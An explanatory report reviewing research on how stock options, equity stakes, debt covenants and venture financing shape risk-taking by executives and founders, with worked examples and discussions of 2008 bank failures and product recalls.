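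The same study gives direct evidence that risk affects pay. After a listing, boards granted chief executives new pay with less exposure to the company's shares. A year's new pay gained about $7,600 less for each percentage point rise in volatility (its vega) and about $12,900 less for each 1 percent rise in the share price (its delta). Executives also cashed in over $1 million more of their options than executives elsewhere. Danger led to fewer options here, but a company with risky opportunities may grant more of them, so a simple correlation between options and risk could overstate or understate how much options increase risk-taking.

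Existing chief executives also still held their old options, and the vega of their total holdings took six years to fall by a statistically significant amount. A board that changes this year's grant therefore changes only part of an executive's incentives.

### Why one accounting reform gave conflicting answers

Until 2005, most American companies could grant options without recording an expense. They set the strike price at the day's share price, and the accounting rules let them value the option at what it would pay if exercised immediately, which was nothing. A new rule, FAS 123R, made companies record an estimate of the option's full value. This made options look more expensive in the accounts without changing how a given option would affect its holder. If companies granted fewer options for that reason, researchers could see whether those companies then took less risk.

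Companies did grant fewer options. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, estimated that options fell by about 17 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay. Bonuses, restricted shares (which an executive must hold for a time before selling) and long-term awards took their place. Vega fell significantly, while delta changed only modestly. Yet Hayes and colleagues found little sign of a matching fall in risky investment, risky financing or share volatility.

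Hayes and colleagues also found that the companies that cut options the most were those where the new accounting charge would have been largest. The cuts had little to do with features such as growth prospects or research budgets. If boards had used options mainly to encourage risk, companies with good growth prospects or large research budgets should have been the most reluctant to cut them. They concluded that favorable accounting had been an important reason for granting options. This is good evidence about why boards granted options, but the options may still have changed executives' behavior, even if boards didn't intend that.

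Chava and Purnanandam (2010), in *CEOs versus CFOs*, found that companies had more debt and less cash when their chief executives had stronger incentives to take risk, while chief financial officers' incentives mattered more for how soon the debt fell due and how much the company smoothed its reported earnings. Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues (2013), in an earlier draft of the hedging study, report that Chava and Purnanandam also found that companies borrowed less and held more cash after the reform weakened chief executives' incentives.

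The 2015 version of the hedging study covers 42 oil and gas producers between 2003 and 2006. A producer can hedge by agreeing today on the price of oil it will deliver later. Bakke and colleagues used 15 companies as a comparison group because the rule should hardly have affected them. These companies either granted their chief executives no options or already recorded the full expense. Relative to them, the others increased their hedging by 27 percentage points of production, from about 23 percent to 50 percent. Their cash flows also became less volatile.

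The sample of 42 companies is small, and the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. One comparison in the 2013 draft, which used a different set of control companies and did not adjust for other differences, gave an increase of 13.6 percentage points.

Carline and colleagues later studied 1,327 companies from 1999 to 2011, excluding 2005. They compared companies that faced an above-average accounting charge with the rest, and measured risk by the industries each company operated in. If a company closes a division in a volatile industry and opens one in a calm industry, this measure falls. After the reform, it fell by about 8 percentage points, or a fifth of its earlier level, among the more affected companies relative to the others.

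Total spending on acquisitions, research and equipment did not change significantly, but the companies moved into safer industries with poorer growth prospects. Carline and colleagues conclude that executives were protecting themselves at the shareholders' expense.

The fall in risk might reflect the dot-com boom and crash, which happened in the earlier years. Technology companies used a lot of options, and their industries would have become calmer afterward whatever their executives did. But Carline and colleagues also found a fall in risk when they matched affected companies with less affected ones in the same industry, which removes much of this concern.

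Some of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. Bakke and colleagues note that a company can change its hedges very quickly, whereas debt and investment take longer and cost more to adjust. When they applied methods like those of Hayes and colleagues to their sample of oil companies, they got results similar to Hayes and colleagues' own, so an unusual sample is unlikely to explain the difference. Carline and colleagues found that companies changed where they invested but not how much, and this change would not be visible in a study of total spending.

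The choice of comparison also matters, because the rule applied to all public companies at about the same time and left no large group unaffected. Researchers had to compare companies it affected more with companies it affected less, or find the few that had already adopted it. Gormley and colleagues add that the change was no surprise. Companies had debated it for years, and more than a hundred had begun voluntarily recording the full expense as early as 2002.

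The awards that replaced options may have further obscured the results. Many companies switched to performance-vesting shares, which, much like options, pay nothing below a performance target and more above it. By 2008 nearly 40 percent of share and option awards had such conditions, according to research that Shue and Townsend cite, and the usual database lacks the detail needed to calculate their vega. A company could therefore appear to have removed convexity from its chief executive's pay while putting much of it back in another form. The oil producers seldom used these awards, which may be one reason the effect is clearer among them.

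The reform probably did reduce risk-taking, at least in decisions that executives could change quickly, but some findings conflict. Chava and Purnanandam found that companies built up cash after the reform, while Carline and colleagues found that the more affected companies ran it down, apparently to pay for moving into new industries. Either could be a cautious response.

### Market-wide and firm-specific risk

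An executive can make the share price more volatile by betting on an unproven product, which adds firm-specific risk, or by expanding into a business that does very well in a boom and badly in a recession, which adds market-wide risk. Both kinds of risk raise the value of an option, but an executive can offset market-wide risk privately, for example by keeping less of their savings in an index fund. Few executives can offset the risk of their own company's new product.

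In *Executive Stock Options, Differential Risk-Taking Incentives, and Firm Value*, Armstrong and Vashishtha (2012) predicted that vega would therefore encourage mainly market-wide risk. They measured risk from a company's mix of industries, an approach that Carline and colleagues later adapted. Chief executives with higher vega ran companies with more market-wide risk but no more firm-specific risk. Armstrong and Vashishtha also compared the companies that executives bought with others they could have bought, and found the same preference for market-wide risk.

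If this is right, options are a poor way to encourage innovation. Armstrong and Vashishtha cite research suggesting that the risk of a new technology is mostly firm-specific until the technology spreads through the economy. Executives might instead make their options more valuable by making the company more sensitive to the business cycle, an exposure shareholders could have gotten themselves by buying different shares.

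The finding is less certain than the prediction. To separate cause from effect, Armstrong and Vashishtha had to assume that factors such as a company's cash and past profits do not directly affect how much of its risk is market-wide, and Gormley and colleagues doubt this. Carline and colleagues also found that both kinds of risk fell after the accounting reform, firm-specific risk by about 7 percentage points and market-wide risk by about 5. The fall in firm-specific risk would be surprising if vega did not affect it.

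### When more options bring more caution

Most studies assume a straight line, with each extra unit of vega having the same effect. Billings and colleagues tested this by starting from the 2006 work of Coles, Daniel and Naveen. They first reproduced its main finding that R&D rises with vega. Then they added a squared term, so that the relation could bend:

R&D = a + b × vega − c × vega²

If b and c are both positive, R&D rises until vega reaches b/(2c) and falls after that. The data bent downward in this way. The pattern weakened when Billings and colleagues compared each chief executive only with themselves at the same company. But that test had an average of 4.4 observations per executive, so it could easily miss a real effect.

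Billings and colleagues also found that future earnings and patents per dollar of R&D grew with vega at low levels, but the gains shrank as vega increased. This pattern was mostly confined to executives with a lot of wealth in the company's shares and options. It did not appear for spending on buildings and equipment, which is usually less risky than research. They infer that executives with a great deal to lose choose safer research projects, which earn less.

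Lower returns on research don't by themselves show that executives are being too cautious, because executives could also be wasting money on bad projects. A 2013 study by Shen and Zhang, which Billings and colleagues discuss, looked at companies that had sharply increased R&D. Those with higher vega had lower profits and share returns afterward, and Shen and Zhang concluded that the executives had invested too much. As evidence that executives are instead being cautious, Billings and colleagues note that the volatility associated with R&D also levels off at high vega.

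Loss aversion may also make executives with stock options more cautious. People judge results as gains or losses from some reference point, and they mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. In *A Behavioral Agency Model of Managerial Risk Taking*, Wiseman and Gomez-Mejia (1998) argue that executives count the present value of their options as money they already have. On this view, the more an option has gained, the more an executive has to lose, so executives with valuable options avoid risks to protect that value.

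The earlier gamble, in which a firm worth 100 ends up worth 160 or nothing with equal chance, shows how this differs from ordinary risk aversion. Suppose the leader feels a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain. Options with a strike price of 60 would pay 40 today, and either 100 or nothing after the gamble. The leader refuses because the possible loss of 40 feels like 80, which outweighs the possible gain of 60. With a strike price of 100, the options pay nothing today, so the leader has nothing to lose and accepts.

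A leader with logarithmic utility and enough outside wealth would accept the first of these gambles. In the behavioral model, outside wealth matters only if it changes what the leader regards as a loss, so someone with a fortune elsewhere may still hate to lose a paper gain.

Several results fit the behavioral model. Shue and Townsend found that new options had a weaker effect on executives who already held many. Hayes and colleagues mention an earlier version of the carcinogen study in which executives whose options had gained more were among those who cut risk. But Ross's magnification effect predicts much the same results, because an option that has gained value also has a higher delta. To tell the two theories apart, researchers would need to know what executives own outside the company and what they regard as already theirs, but company filings contain little about either.

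### Volatility, debt and survival

These studies seldom measure whether a company survived. Shue and Townsend used volatility as their main measure because an executive would want to increase it to make options more valuable. Volatility includes jumps in the share price as well as falls, and it can be a poor guide to the danger of collapse. Suppose one company's shares are equally likely to rise or fall by 29 percent in a year. Another company's shares gain 1 percent in 99 years out of 100 and become worthless in the other. The standard deviation of returns is 29 percent for the first company and about 10 percent for the second, although only the second can be wiped out in a single year. In any year without the disaster, a researcher looking at the second company's share price would see almost no risk.

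Debt is more directly tied to the risk of failure, since a company that cannot pay its lenders may fail. But the increases Shue and Townsend found were small. Ten percent more options raised debt by about 1 percentage point of the company's market value, and a typical company in their sample in 2000 had debts of a little over 20 percent. Going from 21 to 22 percent would seldom determine whether a company survived. R&D is even harder to interpret, because cutting it may make a company safer this year but leave it without a product to sell in ten years.

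The carcinogen study comes closest to addressing whether companies survive, because the danger it examines could bankrupt a company and executives could respond to it. But Gormley and colleagues measured share variance, debt, cash, research and acquisitions, not how many companies failed.

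## Has executive pay contributed to firms' collapses and safety failures?

Nobody has shown that executive pay caused any of the large bank failures of 2008, although the leaders of two failed banks had taken out a great deal of money in the years before. In general, companies that pay executives largely in options tend to have more large losses and, in food and medical devices, more product recalls. Firms close to failure sometimes gamble but often become more careful, depending largely on whether their lenders can stop them from gambling.

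### Chief executives' stakes and bank losses in 2008

A common explanation of the 2008 crisis is that bankers gambled because they shared in the gains but not the losses. If so, banks whose chief executives had the most to lose from a falling share price should have fared best. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this for 95 American banks by comparing each chief executive's holdings at the end of 2006 with the performance of the bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008.

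Banks whose chief executives had a higher delta did worse. A one-standard-deviation increase, which in this sample makes delta nearly five times as large, was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower. Vega had no detectable relation to performance. Large cash bonuses at first seemed to be associated with worse returns, but the relation disappeared once Fahlenbrach and Stulz controlled for bank size and the ratio of book value to market value. Leaving out the investment banks hardly changed the results.

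The chief executives also lost a lot of their own money. On average they held shares worth $61.5 million at the end of 2006 and lost $31.5 million on them over the next two years. A few very large stakes raise these averages, and the median loss was $5.1 million. Executives who saw the crash coming would have sold, but more than three-quarters reported no share sales in those two years. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked for private hedges, which American executives have to report, and found none. They conclude that the executives took risks they wrongly expected to pay off for shareholders.

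This is good evidence against the idea that chief executives knowingly cheated their shareholders. It is much weaker evidence that their incentives were harmless, because a bank's shareholders can gain from risks that hurt everyone else. The average bank in the sample had less than $7 of shareholders' money behind every $100 of assets, so a fairly small loss could wipe out the shareholders. Lenders would bear any further loss, or the government would if it had guaranteed the deposits. As at any heavily indebted firm, a risk-neutral chief executive who owns only shares could gain on average from a wasteful gamble, and owning more shares would not remove that incentive.

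Fahlenbrach and Stulz counted only options when they calculated vega, which is the usual method. They note that this could understate bankers' vega, because a bank's heavy debts make its shares behave like options too.

The 95 banks also provide less evidence than they might seem to. They all went through the same crisis, so the whole result could come from one type of loan that happened to be popular with chief executives who were heavily invested in their banks. Few of the banks had disappeared by the end of 2008. Other firms had bought 12 of them, and 6 had left the stock exchange through bankruptcy or a breach of its rules. The sample is large enough to compare how much banks lost, but it includes hardly enough failures to show what makes a bank collapse.

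### Paper losses and cash withdrawn

Much of the argument has been about two investment banks: Bear Stearns, which JPMorgan bought in an emergency sale in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt that September. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, and Richard Fuld, who ran Lehman, had the two largest stakes in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample. The shares Cayne still held at the time of the sale had been worth $963 million at their peak in early 2007 but brought in $61 million. Fuld's shares fell from $931 million to nothing. Several commentators took these losses as proof that pay could not have been the problem, arguing that nobody would knowingly risk a billion dollars of their own.

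Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, objected that the losses look so large because they are counted from the peak. They added up what each bank's top five executives had taken out since the beginning of 2000, apart from salary. The amounts below are in millions of January 2009 dollars.

| | Cayne | Bear Stearns top five | Fuld | Lehman top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake at the start of 2000 | 360 | 798 | 301 | 601 |
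| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | 88 | 327 | 62 | 164 |
| Net cash from selling shares and options | 289 | 1,106 | 461 | 850 |
| Stake left after the collapse | 12 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain over the whole period | 28 | 664 | 222 | 413 |

Shareholders who held on for the same period lost most of their money. The executives did not have to return any of the bonuses the banks had paid them for record profits that later vanished. Both banks made executives wait about five years before selling most of the shares they received. That did little to slow sales by executives who had been there for decades, because each year they could sell another old award. Each bank's executives sold more shares between 2000 and 2007 than they still held in 2008.

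The two chief executives fared very differently, which the team totals don't show. Fuld made a large net gain, while Cayne made a poor return, gaining $28 million in nine years on a stake that began at $360 million. Cayne kept about twice as many shares as he sold. Nearly all of the gain at Bear Stearns went to the other four executives. Some of the estimates are probably too low, because Bebchuk and colleagues counted undisclosed bonuses as zero.

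The two sets of figures are compatible because Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured losses from the end of 2006, while Bebchuk and colleagues measured gains from 2000. Both groups accept that the executives did not see the collapse coming, but they disagree about what the losses imply. Fahlenbrach and Stulz argue that someone with so much to lose had every reason to protect the bank's long-term value. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that a leader who sells some shares every year can profit from a strategy that might destroy the firm at some unknown date, even if the leader still owns many shares when it fails.

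Who is right depends partly on whether the share price reflected the danger. Suppose a firm's shares are worth 100 under a cautious strategy. A riskier strategy would make them worth 110 if the firm survived, but would have a one-in-five chance of destroying it. If buyers understand this, they will pay only 88, so an executive who wants to sell soon should prefer caution. If they miss the danger, they will pay 110, and an executive can gain 10 by selling to them and leave them with the risk. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concede that their argument fails if the market gets such prices wrong. Investors in 2006 do seem to have missed the danger, which favors Bebchuk and colleagues. But the executives may have missed it too, in which case the incentive would not have affected what they did.

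Cash already withdrawn also counts as outside wealth, which makes ruin easier to bear. Fuld's stake peaked at $931 million, and he took out $523 million. A leader with logarithmic utility, the same stake and $523 million in savings would accept a one in ten chance of losing the whole stake in return for a 19 percent rise in its value if the firm survived. With only $50 million in savings, the same leader would demand a 41 percent rise. In both cases, the leader would still want the firm to survive.

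Still, Bebchuk and colleagues studied two banks already known to have failed. Executives at banks that survived may have sold just as many shares, and if they did, the selling cannot explain why some banks failed and others didn't. Bebchuk and colleagues claim only that the executives had an incentive to take too much risk, not that anyone acted on it. They think the incentive is worth removing either way, since it could influence later executives even if it did not influence these.

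### Do riskier banks simply have to pay more?

Bear Stearns and Lehman paid their leaders unusually well for firms of their size. It is tempting to conclude that high pay led to high risk, but Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015), in *Yesterday's Heroes*, suggest that the risk may have come first. If a firm wants its managers to work hard, it gives them a stake in the results. The same stake is a rougher ride at a risky firm than at a safe one, so a risk-averse manager will want more money to accept it. In their model, total pay is

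T = ū + c(a) + ½γβ²σ²

Here ū is what the manager could get elsewhere, c(a) is the manager's cost of working hard, and the last term is payment for bearing risk. That payment depends on the manager's dislike of risk (γ), the manager's share of the firm's results (β), and the variance of those results (σ²). If two equally risk-averse managers have the same share, but one firm's results are twice as volatile, that firm's payment for risk is four times as large.

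Cheng and colleagues tested this on American banks, securities dealers and insurers from 1992 to 2008. They subtracted the pay expected for a firm's size and line of business, then compared the remainder with the firm's beta in an earlier year. Beta measures how strongly a firm's shares move with the whole market. Where beta was one standard deviation higher, the remaining pay was 0.27 standard deviations higher. Executives at risky and safe firms owned similar percentages of their companies, which must be true for the explanation to hold.

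On a pay scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest, Bear Stearns and the mortgage lender Countrywide had an average rank of 4.9, the insurer AIG 4.4 and Lehman 4.3. JPMorgan had 2.2, and Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway 1.0. The firms with high pay tended to do extremely well when the market rose and extremely badly when it fell.

To make sure that pay had not caused the risk, Cheng and colleagues also used each firm's riskiness in the year its shares first traded, often decades earlier. Firms that started out risky still paid more. The pay packages of the 2000s are therefore unlikely to have created all of the risk, though a firm could have had a pay culture that encouraged risk from the beginning. Causation could also run both ways, with risky firms offering larger packages that then encourage more risk.

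People outside the firm are no better off under this explanation. Cheng and colleagues found no link between high pay and the usual signs that shareholders had lost control of managers. Large professional investors owned larger shares of the risky, high-paying firms. If shareholders wanted those firms' risky strategies, giving shareholders more say over pay would not have prevented them.

### Options and very large losses

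Banks borrow unusually heavily, so it helps to look at other companies. In *Swinging for the fences*, Sanders and Hambrick (2007) asked whether chief executives paid mostly in options produce extreme results, and whether those are more often good or bad. According to a summary from BYU, where Sanders taught, they picked 950 American companies at random from share indexes of large, medium-sized and small firms. They measured options as a share of the chief executive's pay over three years, the company's investment in the fourth year, and its performance in the fifth, compared with what would be expected for a company of that kind.

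Where options made up at least half of pay, 10.1 percent of companies had a very large loss for shareholders and 6.8 percent had a very large gain. Profits were far worse than expected at 6.9 percent of these companies and far better at 3.9 percent. Where options were a fifth of pay or less, very large gains for shareholders were more common than very large losses. Results were also less lopsided at companies whose chief executives owned a lot of shares than at those whose chief executives had a lot of options.

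Sanders and Hambrick think big losses are more common than big wins among leaders paid in options because these leaders choose long shots. A fondness for volatility alone might be expected to increase both together. But someone who shares in the gains and not the losses will look mainly at how much a project could make, and projects with huge possible gains usually fail. Sanders and Hambrick add that such leaders may be slow to notice that a project is going wrong.

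Another possible reason is that boards tend to grant many options when a company is growing fast and investors have high hopes for it, and the shares of such companies have a long way to fall. Sanders and Hambrick controlled for size, industry conditions and the previous year's performance, but no list of controls can cover everything a board knows about its company. More than four-fifths of the option-heavy companies had neither a very large loss nor a very large gain for shareholders. A result that happens to one company in ten is also not rare, and a study of 950 companies can provide some evidence about bad years but very little about a disaster that strikes one company in a thousand.

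### Options and product recalls

Shareholders who dislike these odds can sell their shares, but customers may not know they are exposed to them. In *Throwing caution to the wind*, Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) studied harm to customers by counting product recalls. From 2004 to 2011, they followed 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The sample covered food, drinks and medical devices, and they counted only the FDA's two most serious classes of recall.

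Wowak and colleagues found that companies were more likely to have a recall in a given year if options had made up more of the chief executive's pay in the two years before. They had predicted this because they think options encourage executives to favor speed over thoroughness, which leads to mistakes in design, production and distribution. A leader in a hurry to raise the share price may spend less time on checks without deliberately choosing an unsafe product.

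The link was weaker for long-serving chief executives, and weaker still for founders. In a 2015 article for the University of Notre Dame, where the researchers worked, Gilroy quotes Adam Wowak as saying that founders were "more or less immune" to the effect. A summary by the NC State ERM Initiative, a university group that studies risk management, more cautiously describes the effect on founders as weaker. Wowak suggests that founders care more about protecting the company than about a large payout.

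That may be true, but money could also explain it. A founder who already owns a large block of shares loses a lot if a recall lowers the price, and one year's options hardly change that. Both explanations imply that options don't predict a founder's behavior well. But only a protective motive implies that a founder who has sold most of their shares should still be careful.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger. A company that tests its products thoroughly may find more faults, and so recall more products, than a careless one that leaves bad products on the shelves. Option-heavy pay is unlikely to make companies more thorough, so this probably doesn't explain the result, but it makes the result harder to interpret. Recalls are also fairly common and usually have limited effects. The same habits may lead to both recalls and deadly accidents, but Wowak and colleagues did not have data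 on enough deadly accidents to test this.

### Do firms near failure gamble?

The theory of gambling for resurrection predicts the most reckless behavior from firms that are about to fail. The evidence is split.

In a 2008 study of 40 years of American company data, Assaf Eisdorfer found signs that shareholders of failing firms gamble with lenders' money. A healthy firm usually delays investing when the future is very uncertain, so that it can wait and see. Shareholders of a failing firm have the opposite interest, since only a large swing can save their stake. Eisdorfer found that distressed firms did invest more when volatility was high, and that the investments they made in uncertain times created less value. But Eisdorfer inferred the gambling from when firms invested, and the data did not show whether the projects themselves were risky.

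Many American companies promise their workers a fixed pension and set money aside in a fund to pay for it. *Managerial Risk Taking Incentives and Corporate Pension Policy* (Anantharaman and Lee, 2014) points out that this puts the workers in much the same position as lenders. Joshua Rauh found in 2009 that companies with weak credit ratings and poorly funded pensions generally held more of the fund in cash and government bonds, while strong companies held more in shares. The weak companies did this even though they would have had to pay in less if shares rose, while a government insurer and the workers would have borne much of the loss if shares fell and the company failed.

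A later paper, *Risk shifting in pension investment*, argues that this kind of test can miss companies that gamble with their pensions. The insurer pays only if the company fails and the fund is short of money, so gambling makes sense only for a company that is in distress and has a badly underfunded pension. The paper reports evidence of risk-shifting among American companies that met both conditions. Risk-shifting was less of a problem in Britain, where riskier companies pay more for pension insurance. Anantharaman and Lee connect this to executive pay, finding that companies left their pensions more underfunded when top managers had a high vega, and less so when they had a high delta.

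Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, also found that oil and gas companies took less investment risk as they came closer to distress. Risk is visible in this industry because spending on exploratory wells, which often find nothing, can be separated from spending on wells in fields the companies already know. To check that debt was the reason, Gilje used changes in companies' debt burdens that came from outside events rather than the companies' own plans.

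The companies that cut risk the most had bank loans, debt due soon, or strict covenants, which are loan conditions such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. If a borrower breaks a covenant, the lender has the right to intervene. An executive who expects to need the bank's goodwill in six months has a good reason not to drill a well that is unlikely to succeed.

*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) uses hurricane strikes as something closer to a random test, because a storm can damage a company whatever its leaders are like. After a strike, moderately distressed industrial firms moved into high-risk, low-value lines of business. Severely distressed firms had the most to gain from a gamble, but they did not make this move because they had broken their debt covenants and their creditors had taken more control.

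This explains much of the difference between the findings. Leaders of a troubled firm may well want to gamble, but whether they can depends on whether someone who stands to lose money is watching them. Banks that have lent to an oil company watch it closely. Depositors in the insured thrifts that Akerlof and Romer described had no reason to, since the government would repay them. However, covenants take effect when, for example, earnings fall or debt rises, so a profitable firm with little debt would not trigger them, even if one of its projects had a small chance of destroying it.

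## Do founders and their investors accept more risk than hired managers?

Founders who run large listed companies seem to take more risk than hired managers, mostly in what the company does rather than in how much it borrows. In a young company, investors rather than the founder may push for large gambles. A startup that raises money by selling shares has few lenders to restrain it, and its investors spread their money over many companies, while the founder usually has only one.

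### Why start a company at all?

A founder often has most of their savings and several years of work in a single business. That should make them cautious in running it, and reluctant to start it unless they expect to be well paid for the risk. *Rates of return on private and public businesses* (Bricker, Moore and Volz, 2025) explains that private businesses should return more than listed shares because they are hard to sell, take skill and attention to run, and leave their owners poorly diversified.

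In 2002, the economists Tobias Moskowitz and Annette Vissing-Jørgensen reported that American private businesses returned no more than listed shares from 1989 to 1998. They used a survey in which the Federal Reserve asks families every three years how much their businesses earn and are worth. They estimated the return by comparing the value of all private businesses at the end of each three-year period, plus the profits in between, with the value at the start. They also adjusted for the owners' labor and for businesses that opened or closed.

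Later studies disagree about whether this holds outside the 1990s. Kartashova's *The Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited* (2011) reproduced the result and extended the analysis to 2007. Returns on listed shares fell almost to zero between 1999 and 2001 while returns on private businesses hardly fell, which put private businesses ahead for the whole period since 1989. The published version (2014) found that the two returns were much closer in 2008–2010. Bricker and colleagues found that private businesses fell behind again between 2010 and 2022, and suggest that the 2000s were the exception.

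These figures depend on what owners say their businesses are worth. Some economists think the survey's figures are too high for private businesses' income and too low for their value, although Bricker and colleagues found that the answers match tax records and sale prices fairly well. The survey also covers every kind of private business, including sole proprietorships and partnerships, so it is weak evidence about technology startups.

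Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, studied founders backed by venture capital over a period of about 20 years. The founders received an average of $5.8 million when their company went public or was acquired, but almost three-quarters received nothing, and a few received over a billion dollars. Hall and Woodward compared these rewards and the founders' below-market salaries with the pay from a safe salaried job. They found that for a fairly risk-averse person, the chance to start such a company was worth only slightly more than zero.

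A simplified case shows why a founder might value a stake that pays $5.8 million on average at much less. Suppose the founder has a one in four chance of receiving $23.2 million and otherwise gets nothing. Hall and Woodward's founder has a coefficient of relative risk aversion of two, and so is more cautious than the leader in earlier examples, whose logarithmic utility implies a coefficient of one. This founder would accept about $315,000 in cash for the whole stake with savings of $1 million, but would want about $3.1 million with savings of $20 million.

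Hall and Woodward may have made the career look worse than it is, because they assumed that a founder earns $150,000 a year until the company is sold, listed or closed. Ewens, Nanda and Stanton (2019), in *Founder-CEO Compensation and Non-Diversifiable Risk*, used 2015 and 2017 pay surveys of technology startups. Founders running companies without revenue earned less than $115,000 in cash on average. Chief executives earned nearly $250,000 once the company had some revenue, and $450,000 once revenue passed $50 million. Within three years of starting, 80 percent of founders had left or reached the milestones that bring higher pay.

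A founder can therefore try the career for a few years, take a normal job if the company fails, and earn a good salary if it survives. When Ewens and colleagues put the rising salaries into Hall and Woodward's model, starting a company became worthwhile for nearly everyone with ordinary caution. The main exceptions were young people who already earned over $350,000 and had little saved. A later version, *Founder-CEO Compensation and Selection into Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurship* (2020), found that when new technology changed how long a first product was likely to take, it also changed how many and what kind of people started companies. On this evidence, people don't need an unusual taste for risk to become founders, though some founders may have one.

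### Why venture investors want bigger gambles

A venture fund's success usually depends on one or two companies that grow at least tenfold, according to *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023). The best funds have more failures than others, but also one or two companies that grow thirtyfold or more.

Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 30 startups. If each startup follows a safe plan that doubles the fund's stake, the fund ends up with $300 million. If each follows a bold plan, it has a one in ten chance of turning the $5 million into $150 million, and otherwise it fails. The fund would then have $450 million on average, with an 18 percent chance of doing worse than with the safe plans and a 4 percent chance of losing everything. Each founder, however, would have a 90 percent chance of ending up with a worthless company.

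The fund's managers have another reason to prefer the bold plan. Part of their pay is a share of the fund's profit, which works like an option because they collect it only if the fund returns more than its investors put in.

### How a liquidation preference turns shares into an option

Venture investors usually buy preferred shares with a liquidation preference, which lets them get their money back before holders of common shares, such as the founder, receive anything. If the company sells for a high price, the investors can typically convert their shares into common shares and take a percentage of the price instead.

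Suppose investors pay $40 million for preferred shares that convert into 40 percent of a company, and the founder owns the other 60 percent in common shares. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Sale price | Investors receive | Founder receives | Founder would receive without the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 200 | 80 | 120 | 120 |

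The founder's shares pay nothing unless the company sells for more than $40 million, so the preference acts like the strike price of an option. In practice, investors who get a preference also accept a smaller percentage of the company, which leaves the founder with a larger share of the proceeds if the company is a big success.

Suppose a buyer offers $50 million. The founder could instead bet on a new product that has a one in five chance of making the company worth $200 million and will otherwise leave it worthless. The bet is worth $40 million on average, less than the offer. Without the preference, the founder would get $30 million from the sale and $24 million on average from the bet. With the preference, the founder would get only $10 million from the sale but still $24 million on average from the bet.

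The investors would rather sell, since they would get $40 million from the sale and only $16 million on average from the bet. Preferred shares therefore encourage founders to gamble but make investors more cautious about a company that has disappointed them. Investors want large gambles because they have other holdings, and they want them mainly in companies that could still become huge.

A cautious founder might take the sure $10 million anyway. A founder with logarithmic utility would prefer the bet only if they had more than about $22 million in outside wealth.

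### Cash before a listing

Founders can build up outside wealth by selling some of their shares while the company is still private. Suppose a founder has $1 million in savings and shares worth $100 million, in a company so successful that the liquidation preference no longer matters. A new strategy has an 80 percent chance of doubling the company's value and a 20 percent chance of destroying it. Investors with many other holdings would favor the strategy. But a founder with logarithmic utility would value it the same as having $70 million for certain, and so would rather keep the present $101 million.

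If the founder first sells a tenth of the shares for $10 million, failure would leave the founder with $11 million instead of $1 million. The strategy is now as good to the founder as having $108 million for certain, so the founder accepts it, even though the company's prospects are the same.

Broughman and Wansley argue that investors deliberately make this kind of trade. In their model, founders agree to pursue high-risk strategies in return for early cash if the company grows, job security if it struggles and a soft landing if it fails. The soft landing might be what their summary, *Risk-Seeking Corporate Governance* (2023), calls an acqui-hire, in which another firm buys the startup mainly to employ its staff. Investors could instead pay more for their shares, but the founder would then have a larger stake in the same uncertain company. Early cash moves some of the founder's risk to investors,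 who can bear it more easily.

Broughman and Wansley point out that founders now keep control for longer. Fewer than 10 percent of venture-backed companies that went public in the 1990s and 2000s had share structures that gave some holders extra votes, and the figure has since risen to around 30 percent. They also mention scandals at Uber, WeWork and FTX, where investors did not stop founders from misbehaving. This evidence fits their theory, but it may also be explained by investors competing harder for the best startups. They doubt that competition is the full explanation, because founders own shares too and should welcome oversight that makes the company more valuable. Their argument makes the motive plausible, but they do not show how often it changes what a founder does.

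Early cash can benefit shareholders if it persuades a founder to accept a risky but valuable project. A risk-averse founder whose wealth rises and falls linearly with the company's value will refuse a bet that lowers that value on average, however much cash they have. Founders are more likely to take such a bet when they have both a large cash cushion and common shares that behave like an option, as with the $50 million offer. Even a bet that is good for shareholders can harm customers or the public, who are not part of the deal.

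Founders usually can't sell their shares whenever they like. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, executives of private companies rarely sell shares outside organized sales, partly because staff and investors may take a sale as a sign that the company is in trouble.

### How founder-led companies behave

Founders ran 11 percent of the largest listed American companies studied in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009). Their companies spent more on research, buildings and equipment than companies run by later chief executives, and made more focused acquisitions. Hired managers sometimes buy unrelated businesses to protect their jobs, but these founders seem to have favored related ones.

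Nishikawa (2020), in *Three Essays on Risks of Firms Led by Founder-CEOs*, studied the 1,500 companies in a broad American share index. Founder-led companies had more risk than the others overall and in their operations, but less financial risk, possibly because founders will bet on their own products but don't want to risk losing the company to lenders. A survey of chief executives in China, *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?*, also found that founders took more risk than hired managers.

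None of these studies assigned founders to companies at random. A company still run by its founder is probably younger than average and may have more promising projects to invest in. Lists of large companies also leave out founders who bet everything and lost early, so the surviving founders' risks look safer than they were.

### Leaders who think the risk is small

The Chinese study attributes founders' greater risk-taking to overconfidence. Overconfident leaders overestimate the chance of success, so they may take a large risk believing it is small.

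Researchers can't observe that belief directly, so they look at what executives do with their own money. Executives can usually exercise their options after a few years. If the share price is then well above the strike price, a cautious executive should exercise some options and invest the money elsewhere, because their salary already depends on the same company. Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, classified chief executives of large American companies as overconfident if they persistently failed to reduce their exposure this way.

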